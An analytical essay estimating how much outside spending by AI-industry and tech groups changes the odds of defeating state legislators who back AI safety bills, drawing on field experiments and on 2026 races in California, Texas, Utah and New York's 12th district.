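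News coverage can give a candidate a free way to answer an attack. A US House candidate who gets more mentions than their opponent on television news tends to do 2 to 3 points better in a county, while an equivalent lead in ads goes with a gain of 1 to 3 points. These associations may partly reflect the candidates' strengths, but they suggest that news matters about as much as advertising. In a Senate race, reporters can check an attack and cover the candidate's reply. Few reporters cover a state House primary, so the candidate has to pay to publicize a reply or find allies who will.

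### Mail in state legislative races

Campaigns have let researchers test their mail in several state legislative races, all general elections. The table below gives results from Kalla and Broockman's appendix, along with some for other kinds of contact.

| Race | Contact | Effect on support (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| New Jersey Assembly, safe incumbents | Mail | 1.6 | 3.6 |
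| Connecticut legislature, safe incumbent | Mail | −2.2 | 3.7 |
| North Carolina legislature, three close races, 2014 | Mail | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Colorado Senate, three close races, 2012 | Mail in August, measured within days | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| The same Colorado races | Mail in August, measured in October | −0.7 | 2.1 |
| The same Colorado races | Mail in October, measured within days | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Michigan House, five races | Phone calls | −4.2 | 5.3 |
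| State House, long-shot challenger | Facebook ads | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Only the August mail in Colorado had a clear effect, and it had vanished by October. The effect of canvassing also faded in a 2015 special election for the Washington state legislature, where candidates and outside groups together spent nearly $2 million. Canvassing moved voters by about 6 points in September, but only by a statistically uncertain 2 points when researchers asked again after the election.

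These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to unseat a legislator in November, but they don't prove that mail is useless. A mail program that shifted 2 points of the vote from one candidate to the other would reverse a race with a margin of less than 4 points, and most of these experiments were too small to detect such an effect. They also measured one program at a time, usually on top of everything else the campaign was doing. An entire outside campaign may have a larger effect, as Kalla and Broockman acknowledge.

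In exceptional cases, late persuasion seems to have worked in a general election. In Oregon's 2008 Senate race, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters to find those who shared its position, then sent them mail correcting the belief that the Republican incumbent agreed with them. Support for his opponent rose by 3.9 points among the recipients. The incumbent disagreed with these voters on an issue they cared about, and the group had paid to identify them individually. A group opposing an AI safety bill would struggle to copy this unless it found voters who opposed the bill and cared strongly about it. It would more likely attack the legislator over something else.

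### Advertising wears off within days

In January 2006, Rick Perry's campaign for governor of Texas let four political scientists, Alan Gerber, James Gimpel, Donald Green and Daron Shaw, randomize when its advertising started in 18 of 20 media markets. They also randomized how many television ads ran each week, and interviewers surveyed voters every day. J-PAL's *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads* reports that Perry's standing was 4.73 points better in weeks when the television ads ran, but a week later the effect was −0.17 points, practically zero. The radio ads had no significant effect.

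The heaviest television schedule cost about $3 million a week, or less than $5 for each voter persuaded. That is cheap, but the voters did not stay persuaded until the election.

The speed of this decay depends on the office. In the 2000 presidential race, the effect of an ad fell by half in about four days, but a small part of it lasted at least six weeks. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, ads moved voters more at first, but about half of the effect was gone by the next day, and there was no sign that any of it lasted. So weak opinions seem to be easier to change but also quicker to change back. The Bayesian example leaves out this decay because its voter never forgets a mailer.

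Because the effects of advertising fade quickly, an outside group has a reason to spend late. A late attack also leaves the candidate less time to raise money for a reply. But in a state where people vote by mail over several weeks, many ballots will be in before the last weekend, so the group has to advertise throughout the voting period, which makes the race more expensive.

Researchers know less about how quickly these effects fade in primaries. The earlier primary experiments in Kalla and Broockman's collection all took place close to election day, and the Philadelphia canvass is the main evidence that an effect can last for weeks. That canvass used doorstep conversations, which people may remember better than a video ad.

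### What happened after *Citizens United*

Experiments measure votes, but *d* is about who wins. The *Citizens United* decision can be used to study winners because it changed the law in only some states. According to *Citizens United, States Divided* (Spencer and Wood, 2014), about half the states had banned corporate independent expenditures, and the ruling struck down those bans. The other states, where the spending was already legal, show what might have happened without the ruling. Comparing the changes in the two groups removes any national trend that affected both equally. Outside spending rose by about twice as much in the states that lost their bans, according to a fact sheet from the Roosevelt Institute (2025), a progressive think tank.

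*The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) estimated that the *Citizens United* ruling raised a Republican's chance of winning a state House race by about 4 percentage points on average, and by 10 or more in several states. *After Citizens United* (Abdul-Razzak, Prato and Wolton, 2020) used a similar design and also found strong evidence of Republican gains. Its estimates include the effect of *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, the 2010 appeals court decision that led to super PACs.

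An average change of 4 points in the chance of winning could mean a large effect in the races that attracted the money, because most state House seats are safe and outside groups ignore them. If groups campaigned seriously in a quarter of the races and had no effect elsewhere, the change in those races would have been 16 points. If they campaigned seriously in half of the races, it would have been 8.

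This is the closest available measure of a change in the chance of winning, but it has serious problems as an estimate of *d*. It concerns a party's chances across a whole state, while *d* concerns one legislator whom a group has chosen to attack. The timing is also a problem, because the ruling came in January 2010 and Republicans won a landslide in state legislatures that November. If the states that had banned the spending would have swung further to the right anyway, the estimated effect of money would include part of that swing. Legislatures also drew new district maps after the 2010 census, and if a party drew better maps for itself in those states, later results would be biased in the same way.

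These findings are also in tension with the field experiments, which suggest that campaign contact hardly changes votes in general elections. Abdul-Razzak and her coauthors suggest that outside ads make voters pay more attention to the individual candidates and less to their party labels. Alternatively, the money may have worked without persuading many people, if groups used it to raise turnout or if the prospect of their support encouraged stronger candidates to run. A campaign against one legislator could also benefit in these ways, but only if it began early enough to recruit a challenger.

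The ruling appears to have changed policy as well as elections. The Roosevelt Institute reports that legislators in the affected states cut corporate tax rates by 4 to 8 percent, while unrelated policies such as gun control didn't change. The cuts could have come partly from new members and partly from old members who wanted to avoid becoming targets, so they don't help to separate *d* from the fear of being attacked.

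### Why win rates are misleading

The share of their candidates who won, which political groups like to publish, is weak evidence of what their money did, because groups often choose candidates who are likely to win. A donor who wants a grateful legislator has good reason to support the favorite, and so does a super PAC that wants to look powerful.

If a group supports ten candidates who each have an 80 percent chance of winning, and its money raises each chance to 85 percent, it can expect to win 8.5 races instead of eight, a gain of half a seat. If another group supports ten underdogs and raises each one's chance from 20 percent to 35 percent, it can expect to win 3.5 races instead of two, a gain of 1.5 seats. The second group's money adds three times as many seats, but the first group will have a much better record to show its donors.

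The bias can also run the other way. Groups rush to help incumbents in trouble, so heavy spending in support of an incumbent may be a sign that they were already likely to lose. That may partly explain why Jaime Andrade lost his Illinois House seat despite more than $700,000 of outside support.

In the television data, a simple comparison overstated the effect of ads almost ninefold, even though it used thousands of observations. Across counties in presidential elections between 2000 and 2016, an advantage of 100 ads was associated with an extra 0.158 points of the vote. The estimate fell to 0.043 points after accounting for each county's usual political leaning, and to 0.018 in the strictest comparison, between neighboring counties in the same year. A count of ten or twenty legislative races is much more vulnerable to this kind of error.

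Estimating *d* from real races requires knowing how likely the candidate was to lose before the money arrived. Early polls can help, but few organizations poll state legislative primaries. The best solution would be for a group to list the districts where it was willing to spend and choose among them at random. Kalla and Broockman suggested such an experiment, in which a party committee would randomize its target districts.

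### A range for the effect on defeat

A shift in votes changes the winner only if the race is close enough. The same 4-point shift can matter a great deal in an open race but hardly at all against a popular incumbent. The next table shows how assumed shifts change the chance of defeat in a two-candidate primary.

The shifts come from the evidence on primaries. The smallest, 1.2 points, is the average that gives the most weight to precise experiments. The middle one, 4.5, is Kalla and Broockman's pooled average. The largest, 9, is the effect of canvassing in Philadelphia by the last week, and applying it to a whole district is generous because no campaign speaks to every voter. The table also relies on the assumption that actual results follow a bell curve around the expected result, with a standard deviation of 8 points for incumbents and 10 for open seats. Both standard deviations are guesses,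 and the one for open seats is larger because their candidates have no record in the office.

| Targeted candidate's position | Chance of losing without the spending | *d* if 1.2 points shift | *d* if 4.5 points shift | *d* if 9 points shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Incumbent expected to get 65% | 3% | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Incumbent expected to get 60% | 11% | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Even race for an open seat | 50% | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

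For an incumbent with a credible primary opponent, a defensible range for *d* is 0.01 to 0.20, with a central guess of about 0.06. It could be above that range for an incumbent who is already weak. An incumbent with no opponent can't lose the primary, so *d* is zero unless the group finds someone to run. In November, *d* is also close to zero for an incumbent whose district is safe for their party, unless the opponent belongs to the same party.

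Let *d* be the increase in the chance that the candidate the group opposes will lose. For a competitive open seat, a reasonable range for *d* is 0.05 to 0.30, with a central guess of about 0.15. Open seats are better investments for a group that wants friendlier legislators in general. They are less useful for punishing a vote on a bill, because the legislator who cast it is leaving. The exception is when that legislator is running for the open seat, as several did in the 2026 congressional primaries.

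The range for incumbents is especially uncertain. It relies on experiments in other kinds of primaries, and many of those experiments promoted a candidate instead of attacking one. None tested a campaign costing several hundred thousand dollars in a district where fewer than 20,000 people vote. Such a campaign might move more than 9 points if nobody answered it, or it might annoy voters and move none. The cost of defeating a legislator is the price of the race divided by *d*, so a range of 0.01 to 0.20 for *d* makes the highest cost estimate twenty times the lowest.

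## What did tech money buy in state races in California, Texas and Utah?

In 2026, outside groups ran far larger campaigns in California than any that political scientists have tested in a state legislative race. Tech companies and investors spent at least $50 million on the state's legislative elections, and at least nine of the Democrats they backed won. That comes to about $5.6 million per winner. The cost per changed result would be the same only if all nine would otherwise have lost, and some of them were never in much danger of losing.

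Tech groups spent money on two kinds of races. In safe Democratic seats, they backed one Democrat over another, usually the more moderate one. In seats either party could win, they mostly tried to protect Republicans.

### Assembly District 67

Ada Briceño, co-president of a hotel workers' union, ran for the open seat in Assembly District 67 with the California Democratic Party's endorsement. In April, her internal polling showed her solidly ahead of the next Democrat, Cerritos city councilmember Mark Pulido. Interest groups spent $9.2 million promoting Pulido and attacking Briceño between April 9 and the June 2 primary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Silicon Valley spending spree*. Pulido's own campaign spent another $600,000.

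The Republican Paulo Morales came first in the June primary with 31.6 percent. Pulido took the other place on the November ballot with 25.9 percent to Briceño's 23.6, a margin of 1,996 votes out of 89,596 in the uncertified count in Critical Report's *Democrats Annalisa Perea and Deborah Klein Lopez Frontrunners* (2026). Pulido won in November. The four Democrats in the primary had taken 62 percent of the vote between them, so Briceño would probably have beaten Morales too. If the money changed who holds the seat, it did so by changing which Democrat got through the primary.

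AI companies paid for only a small part of this. *Money Floods AD-67 Race* (Hews, 2026) reports spending from filings up to May 29. Grow California, Larsen and Draper's committee, had spent more than $3.2 million, and California Leads, the Meta and Google committee, had spent $1.26 million. Airbnb had spent nearly $1 million, a hotel association nearly $900,000, a committee for landlords and life sciences companies more than $700,000, the state Chamber of Commerce's committee more than $325,000, and Uber $264,000. On Briceño's side, her union and two casino committees had spent about $750,000.

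Most of these groups had reasons to oppose her unrelated to AI. She had fought for hotel workers and for limits on short-term rentals, and the ads attacked her role as a union president and claimed she was soft on crime. Briceño told the Los Angeles Times that her opposition to job losses from AI was one of several reasons for the attacks. Jodi Balma, a political scientist at Fullerton College, thought businesses wanted to keep her from writing pro-union laws.

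Briceño has no doubt that she lost because of the money. For that to be true, the spending must have moved about 1,000 voters from her to Pulido, or 1.8 percent of the people who voted for a Democrat. The average shift in field experiments on primaries, 4.5 points, would have been more than enough, but a cautious reading of those experiments gives a shift of 1.2 points, which would have fallen just short. If the groups moved only the 1,000 voters they needed, they spent about $9,200 per voter.

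Another possible explanation is that Pulido was popular at home in Cerritos, which is in the Los Angeles County part of the district. That part cast only about a fifth of the votes, but the California Secretary of State's *State Assembly District 67* results had him 3,646 votes ahead of Briceño there as of June 9. She led by 1,354 in the Orange County part, the Secretary of State reported, despite the spending against her. But Pulido was already well known in Cerritos in April, when her polling had him well behind. Unless that poll was wrong, something changed in the next eight weeks, and $9.2 million of advertising is the most obvious explanation. Campaigns tend to release favorable polls, so some doubt remains. Still, of all the California races, this is the one where money most likely changed the winner.

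### Senate District 26

Outside groups spent about as much in Senate District 26, a safe Democratic seat in Los Angeles County that the progressive senator María Elena Durazo was leaving. About $9 million supported Sara Hernandez, an attorney with more moderate positions on healthcare and new development. Grow California provided $4.6 million of that. Committees backed by the state nurses' association and an environmental group spent $450,000 on her opponent, the environmental advocate Sarah Rascón, and Hernandez won.

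Hernandez's side had twenty times as much outside money, but the evidence that it decided the race is weaker than in District 67 because no early poll shows her behind. Critical Report's *Sara Hernandez Outpaces Fellow Democrats in California Senate District 26* (2026) reported that she led the other Democrats in the June primary. Robert Rivas, the speaker of the Assembly, had endorsed her. Durazo endorsed Rascón, which should have helped Rascón in a district that had elected Durazo. Grow California had been active since January, so its money may have helped to produce Hernandez's June lead, but she could also have been the favorite from the start.

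### Two districts where the tech-backed Democrat lost

Assembly District 12 covers parts of Marin and Sonoma counties, north of San Francisco. Grow California spent nearly $4 million there to help Eric Lucan, a Marin County supervisor, against Jackie Elward, a progressive city councilmember from Rohnert Park in Sonoma County. Committees backed by real estate and insurance agents also helped Lucan. The state's Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC 2026) lists $1.575 million in contributions to the outside effort for Elward.

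Elward almost missed the November ballot. Lucan led the primary with 28.1 percent, and Elward came second with 21.5 percent, 428 votes ahead of a Republican. Lucan would have had an easy race against the Republican in a heavily Democratic district, but he faced Elward instead and lost.

David McCuan, a political scientist at Sonoma State, believes the spending backfired. He thinks it came early and without coordination, made Elward better known, and turned voters' dislike of tech money against Lucan, who had disavowed the spending. Elward used the issue in her campaign. Before the election, KQED reported, she told a supporter in Petaluma that billionaires should have no influence on the race.

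A backlash is plausible, but the same group spent about as much in District 67 and its candidate won. Local loyalties also mattered in District 12. In early counts of the primary, Elward led Lucan by 29.3 percent to 18.7 in her home county, while Lucan led by 34.3 to 15.3 in his, according to the California Secretary of State's *State Assembly District 12* (2026) results. About half of the primary voters had chosen someone else, and Elward may have appealed to more of them than Lucan did.

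Tech groups lost a second contest between Democrats in Assembly District 68, an open seat centered on Santa Ana in Orange County. Jessie Lopez and David Penaloza both sat on the Santa Ana City Council. Lopez had helped pass a rent control ordinance and had survived a recall attempt by the police union, so landlords and police had at least as much reason to oppose her as AI companies did.

*Big Tech and Big Business are spending millions to block progressives* (2026), California Political Review's partial reprint of a CalMatters analysis, reports that the contest between Penaloza and Lopez was the most expensive competitive legislative race of the fall as of mid-October. California Leads had recently spent $1.4 million on ads for Penaloza, and Grow California had spent $1.3 million. Grow California had also spent $770,000 opposing Lopez before the primary, and a business committee raised $1.1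 million to support Penaloza. These sums total roughly $4.5 million, compared with the $2.5 million a union-backed committee raised for Lopez.

Penaloza finished 788 votes ahead of Lopez in June, but Lopez won in November by 4,126 votes, or 51.9 percent to 48.1. The November figures come from a nearly complete count in *Another win for the far left as Jessie Lopez defeats David Penaloza*, a post on New Santa Ana, a local blog critical of Lopez. The $4.5 million in spending did not produce the 2-point shift that would have reversed the result.

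The table compares these four races with Assembly District 47, a contested seat. The totals are approximate because they combine money that groups spent with money that committees raised, and cover slightly different periods. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Race | Type of seat | Outside money for the tech-backed candidate | Outside money on the other side | Result for the tech-backed candidate | Margin |
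|---|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Assembly 67 (June) | Open, leans Democratic | $9.2 million | $0.75 million | Pulido advanced | 2.2 points |
| Senate 26 | Open, safe Democratic | $9 million | $0.45 million | Hernandez won | — |
| Assembly 12 | Open, safe Democratic | $4 million | $1.6 million | Lucan lost | — |
| Assembly 68 | Open, safe Democratic | $4.5 million | $2.5 million | Penaloza lost | 3.9 points |
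| Assembly 47 | Contested, Republican incumbent | $2 million | Under a fifth as much | Wallis lost | — |

In the first four races, the tech-backed Democrat won when their side had at least twelve times as much outside money as the other side, and lost when it had less than three times as much. This fits the idea that an attack works best when nobody pays to answer it. The pattern might also be a coincidence, or the candidates' chances might have determined the spending. Unions had limited money and presumably spent it where they thought their candidate could win, which would have left the weaker progressives with the least help.

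Four races are also too few to measure the effect on defeat, *d*. If each race would have been a coin toss without the money, the expected number of tech wins is two if the money had no effect, 2.6 if *d* was 0.15 (the central guess for open seats), and 3.2 if *d* was 0.30. The actual number was two, which would be unsurprising in any of these cases. Grow California's overall record was better, since the Los Angeles Times counted only two districts where its candidate trailed, but a full list of its winners would include favorites.

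### Meta's five candidates

The record of Meta's own California committee is the most relevant to AI bills because the committee exists to elect legislators receptive to "AI innovation." Of the five Democrats who shared its $2.6 million, at least three won: Annalisa Perea, Andrae Gonzales and Scott Sakakihara, a former executive at the data analysis company Palantir. Sakakihara got more than half of the money, so the other four shared less than $1.3 million.

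Perea and Gonzales probably didn't need Meta's money. In the June primaries, Perea beat the other Democrat in her race by 45 percent to 20, and Gonzales beat the other Democrat in his by 37 percent to 27. Each then faced a Republican in a district where Democrats had taken more than 60 percent of the primary vote. Meta's contribution to both races was small by California standards, and far too small to explain leads of 25 and 10 points.

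Of the three, only Sakakihara might plausibly have won because of Meta's spending. Even then, the company would have gained one friendly vote out of 40 in the state Senate, and only if his opponent would have voted differently on AI.

It is hard to know how the new members will vote. In KALW's *Tech money proves effective in state elections* (2026), Kate Wolffe reported that eight of the nine tech-backed winners are new to the legislature. A few have promised guardrails on AI, though she thought their records suggested more sympathy for data centers and lighter rules. Shaun Bowler, a political scientist at UC Riverside, expects both tech money and their districts' interests to influence their votes. The replacement factor, or *r*, is the chance that a new member who replaces a supporter of a bill votes against it. It can't be estimated from the 2026 elections until these members have voted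 on an AI safety bill.

### The contested seats

In the fall, California Leads spent $1.1 million supporting Greg Wallis, an incumbent Republican assemblyman from Riverside County. A committee funded by oil and gas companies spent about $450,000, and so did an offshoot of Legislative Action PAC, a new committee for Republican candidates whose major funders include Google. By September, Wallis's campaign had outspent that of his Democratic opponent, Leila Namvar, by six to one, and outside spending had favored him by more than five to one. The Democratic Party then gave Namvar's campaign about $1.8 million, and Wallis lost.

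Greg Wallis would have been vulnerable in any year. NBC Palm Springs' *Leila Namvar Leads Assembly District 47 Race as Greg Wallis Remains Optimistic* (2026) reported that he had won in 2022 by 85 votes. In the June primary he got 48 percent of the vote, and the two Democrats together got 52 percent.

The national swing toward Democrats seems to account for the rest. It was visible in Assembly District 58, also in Riverside County, where the Republican Leticia Castillo had beaten Clarissa Cervantes by nearly 600 votes in 2024. KVCR's *Clarissa Cervantes declares victory over Leticia Castillo* (2026) reported that Cervantes led the rematch by 61 percent to 39 with more than half of the ballots counted. No plausible advertising campaign could have offset a swing of that size. Late ballots may narrow the lead, and Castillo had not conceded.

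California Leads also backed two Republicans who lost, state senator Tony Strickland and Ed Musgrove, a candidate for state Senate in San Diego. All three men might have done worse without the money, so their defeats don't prove it was useless. But the defeats are consistent with the field experiments, in which campaign contact in general elections persuaded almost nobody. When party labels are on the ballot and one party is having a very good year, a few hundred thousand or even a million dollars from a friendly group does little to protect the other party's incumbents. It would probably do just as little to defeat an incumbent whose party was doing well.

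### Texas and Utah

A committee backed by Meta spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas in March 2026, including races for comptroller and the legislature. The Texas Tribune reports the total but doesn't break it down by race, so the figure doesn't show how much a serious effort in a legislative district costs or whether the money changed any result.

The total is small for a state that size, less than a third of what Grow California spent in Assembly District 12 alone. Meta owns data center campuses in Texas, so its immediate interest there may be more in electricity and water than in rules for AI models. The leaders of both chambers have made data centers a priority for the 2027 session. A legislator who is friendly to Meta on data centers could still vote for an AI safety bill.

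The Utah case is often described as a victory over AI money. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had written an AI transparency bill, and the White House pressured him to drop it as part of its campaign against state AI laws. He ran for the state Senate in 2026, criticized AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money throughout the campaign, and won his primary in June. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* presented the result as a sign that challenging the industry isn't politically toxic.

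Fiefia, a Republican in a Republican state, defied a Republican White House over an AI bill and moved up to a higher chamber. But Axios names no group that spent money against him, so he may have campaigned against spending that never happened. Unless filings show that someone did spend against him, his victory is evidence that primary voters will tolerate support for AI regulation, but only weak evidence about whether a legislator can survive a well-funded attack.

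### Prices compared with Illinois

Outside groups spent about $10 million on the Assembly District 67 race, 14 times the highest known total in an Illinois legislative primary. The Senate District 26 race was almost as expensive.

California's larger districts account for part of the gap. An average Assembly district has about 494,000 residents, four and a half times as many as an Illinois House district. But outside groups still spent three to four times as much per resident in the most expensive California races as in the most expensive Illinois races. They spent about $20 per resident in Assembly District 67, compared with about $6.50 in the most expensive Illinois House race, and nearly $10 in Senate District 26, compared with less than $3 in the most expensive Illinois Senate race.

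District 67 looks even more expensive when spending is divided by votes cast. The groups spent $112 per vote in the June primary, compared with $13 to $24 in the Illinois legislative races and $91 in the state's 2nd congressional district. This suggests that a state legislative race can be expensive per voter when several industries want the same candidate to lose.

Tech money made these races more expensive, but they were already expensive. In 2024, before Grow California or California Leads existed, outside groups spent more than $20 million on four races between Democrats around Los Angeles, an average of over $5 million each. The most expensive, in Senate District 35, drew more than $7 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *These special interests are spending big to influence which Democrats win* (2024). Oil companies, unions and police groups were among the spenders. In District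 67, the 2026 total was more than triple the amount the last time the seat was open, according to campaigner Crystal Zermeño's CalMatters commentary, *Tech billionaires are spending millions to reshape California's Legislature* (2026).

The price of a race, *c*, is what one outside group spends on it, not everyone's spending combined. Grow California spent between about $4 million and $4.6 million in each of Assembly Districts 12 and 67 and Senate District 26, so about $4 million is a reasonable estimate of *c* for a hard-fought open seat in California, though it could easily be off by a factor of two. A comparable effort in Illinois costs a few hundred thousand dollars.

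An opponent of an AI bill might pay less than this if others shared the cost. In District 67, California Leads supplied only about an eighth of the total, because hotels, landlords, Airbnb and a crypto billionaire also wanted Briceño to lose. But those groups would have no reason to help defeat a moderate who gets along with landlords and employers and has only voted for an AI safety bill. The AI companies would have to pay for the whole campaign themselves, and other business groups might support the moderate.

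### How many incumbents were attacked over an AI vote?

No published account of these races describes a group spending money to defeat a sitting state legislator over a vote on an AI bill. Briceño, Rascón, Elward and Lopez were running for open seats. None had voted on an AI bill in the legislature, and only Elward, who wanted AI moratoriums, had made opposition to the technology a clear part of her platform. Tech groups are known to have spent heavily on two incumbents, Wallis and Strickland, both of whom they wanted to keep in office.

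A small mail campaign in an obscure district could have escaped notice, so the true number may be above zero, but a campaign on the scale of the one in District 67 would have been hard to miss. The committees tracked in the Illinois primaries had also attacked no incumbents by the last days of the campaign.

There were many incumbents to target. They ran in 67 of California's 80 Assembly districts in June 2026, according to Critical Report's list, and all of them advanced to November. But the big fights between Democrats over Assembly seats all took place in the 13 open districts. Only six of the 51 Democratic incumbents drew another Democrat as their November opponent. In the three of those six districts with published counts, the incumbent led the challenger by at least 32 points in June. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who has written several of the state's AI bills and would be an obvious person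 to make an example of, faced no other Democrat and won 66 percent of the vote.

Tech groups may have judged that incumbents like these were too hard to beat. The central guesses for *d* would support that judgment: 0.15 for a competitive open seat and 0.06 for an incumbent with a credible primary opponent. At $4 million a race, defeating one more opponent in an open seat would cost about $27 million on average, and unseating one more incumbent about $67 million. California groups also have the simpler option of waiting for term limits to remove a legislator they dislike.

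They may also have had no wish to punish anyone. Grow California and California Leads say they have no AI agenda, and a group that wants a more moderate legislature has no particular reason to target the supporters of one bill. Or the threat may have been enough, if some legislators softened or dropped AI bills to avoid being targeted. Election results can't distinguish between these explanations, and without an attack to study, they can't improve the estimate of *d* for incumbents.

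## What happened in open congressional primaries?

Leading the Future attacked one state legislator over an AI law in 2026, but only when he ran for Congress. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, sought an open House seat in Manhattan, and the network spent over $8 million to stop him. He lost by 4 points. The race was the closest thing to a test of targeting in 2026, but the result is hard to interpret because other groups spent more than twice as much to help him.

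### Why these primaries resemble state legislative races

An open primary in a safe district has most of the features that make a state legislative race cheap to influence. New York's 12th congressional district is heavily Democratic. Jerry Nadler, its departing congressman, won his last election with 81 percent of the vote, so the winner of the Democratic primary was almost certain to take the seat. The eight Democrats on the ballot differed little on policy. Bores couldn't think of a disagreement with Micah Lasher, the fellow assemblyman who went on to beat him, when a reporter asked him to name one.

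Congressional races are still bigger than state legislative races, and reporters follow them more closely. Nearly 108,000 people voted in that primary, about six times as many as in Illinois's 12th state House district.

These primaries matter to state legislators because they are often the next step in a career. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who both wrote state AI laws, won House seats in November with Public First's help, NDTV Profit reported. A legislator who is hard to beat in a state race loses the advantages of incumbency when running for an open seat in Congress, so an opponent of AI rules can wait until then to challenge them.

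But beating a state legislator in a congressional race doesn't change the vote on a state bill. Bores would have left the Assembly if he had won. Spending against him could still affect federal law or frighten other legislators.

### Texas and North Carolina

Leading the Future's early successes were cheap. Fox News reported that the network spent a combined $1.4 million on four Texas Republicans, who all won their March primaries or reached a runoff. The money seems to have gone to only three of them. The Texas Tribune lists about $747,000 for Chris Gober, $511,000 for Jessica Steinmann and almost $130,000 for Jace Yarbrough, which adds up to about $1.4 million.

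The fourth, Tom Sell, got no help from the network in the first round but took 40 percent of the vote, more than double any rival's share. The network then spent $579,000 on him in the opening weeks of the runoff. Yarbrough also finished first and became the nominee when the runner-up withdrew.

The money is more likely to have helped Gober than the other three, since the network paid for nearly half of the advertising on his behalf. But he had other advantages. He had been the chief lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC, and the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) described him as an ally of Donald Trump. Trump's endorsement could matter more than the ads in a Republican primary, but neither Fox News nor the Tribune reports whether he had endorsed any of the four.

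In North Carolina's 1st District, Fox News credited a six-figure ad purchase with putting Laurie Buckhout ahead of a crowded Republican field. That is a large effect to attribute to a purchase of that size, and checking it would require a poll from before the ads ran.

The network next pledged $1.5 million to three more Republicans, two of whom Trump had already endorsed, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa. Flint's opponent Al Olszewski lost by 30 points after a super PAC spent $877,000 on ads for Flint. Olszewski blamed the money in the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026). Reversing a 30-point margin would take a 15-point shift, more than three times the average that field experiments have found in primaries, so Flint would very probably have won without the ads.

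By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates that Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Two still awaited their primaries and only Jesse Jackson Jr. in Illinois had lost, so Sell must have won his May runoff. This record mostly shows that the network was good at choosing candidates. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that AI groups were looking for "kindred spirits" who already agreed with them.

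In the Texas races, the network spent about half a million dollars per candidate, including Sell's runoff money. That is a reasonable estimate of *c* for an open congressional primary where the other side of the AI debate stays out. The races provide almost no evidence about *d*, because nobody knows how many of the four candidates would have lost without the money.

### Alex Bores and New York's 12th district

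Bores entered the race in October 2025, and Leading the Future came out against him in November. On December 10, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) described the network's first two ads of the election cycle, one for Gober and one against Bores. In an early ad, the network claimed that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. Later ads attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir and for taking donations from its employees, even though the network's own donors included Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder.

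Bores used the attack to raise money. By February, his campaign was telling donors that the industry planned to spend $10 million against him. City & State (2026) found that almost half of his money came from California addresses. Berkeley alone supplied 17 percent, slightly more than Manhattan.

*AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) reports that groups opposing Bores had spent more than $2.4 million by April 9. In early June, Transformer's campaign finance tracker showed $4.2 million spent against him and $5.5 million for him. Spending for him then far exceeded spending against him. Public First's Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy, reported to the federal election regulator (FEC, 2026) that it had spent $3.9 million as of June 9. It spent more than $13 million in total, so at least $9 million of that came in the last two weeks.

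Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* reports final spending of more than $8 million against Bores and more than $19 million for him. The pro-Bores total includes $3.3 million from a super PAC funded by Grow California's Chris Larsen and $2.5 million from DREAM NYC, a group backed by AI workers and people in the AI safety movement. Sledge's lower total of $21.3 million covers only the two main networks. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg separately provided at least $10 million to support Lasher.

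The polls shifted a lot, partly because so many voters were undecided. The table shows one poll from each stage of the race, along with the result.

| Date | Pollster | Bores | Lasher | Jack Schlossberg | Undecided |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| February 4–9 | Schoen Cooperman | 9% | 8% | 23% | 33% |
| February 26–27 | Public Policy Polling | 20% | 19% | 18% | 30% |
| April 16–22 | Honan Strategy Group | 19% | 28% | 20% | 23% |
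| May 16–17 | Emerson College | 20% | 22% | 11% | 32% |
| June 23 | Primary result | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% | — |

Three other polls in May had Bores ahead by between 1 and 4 points. Lasher won by 41,940 votes to 37,637.

### Did the money beat him or raise him up?

The argument that Leading the Future's spending defeated Bores starts from the narrow margin. Bores would have won if 2,152 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead. That is 2.7 percent of the people who voted for either man, and field experiments on primaries make a shift of that size plausible. It would be much more plausible if nobody had advertised for Bores, but a better-funded campaign supported him. Lasher's own backers also spent more than Leading the Future did.

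Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which advocates AI regulation, argues the opposite. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash lifted him to within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, an NPR story carried by Michigan Public on the eve of the primary, concluded that the ads, mailers and texts had mainly raised Bores's profile.

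But Lasher rose from single digits too. The poll that had Bores at 9 percent in early February had Lasher at 8, and Lasher ended up with 39 percent without any AI company attacking him. Both men gained as undecided voters made up their minds and Schlossberg's support collapsed. That poll also came two months after the attack ads began, so it doesn't show where Bores stood before them. Bores's rise is therefore weak evidence of a backlash among voters.

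On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores had a 10 percent chance of winning when Leading the Future entered the race and 31 percent the day before the vote. Lasher's chance also rose, from 61 percent to 68, so Bores gained mainly at the expense of the other candidates. Lasher was the favorite at both points and had endorsements from Nadler and Governor Hochul, so he would probably have won even if no AI group had spent anything.

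If Kalshi's traders were about right in November, Bores already had a 90 percent chance of losing, so the increase in that chance from an attack (*d*) could not have been more than 0.10. An $8 million attack would therefore have cost at least $80 million for each additional defeat. The increase could have been larger only if Public First had been going to support Bores even without the attack, because he would then have had a better chance of winning for the attack to reduce.

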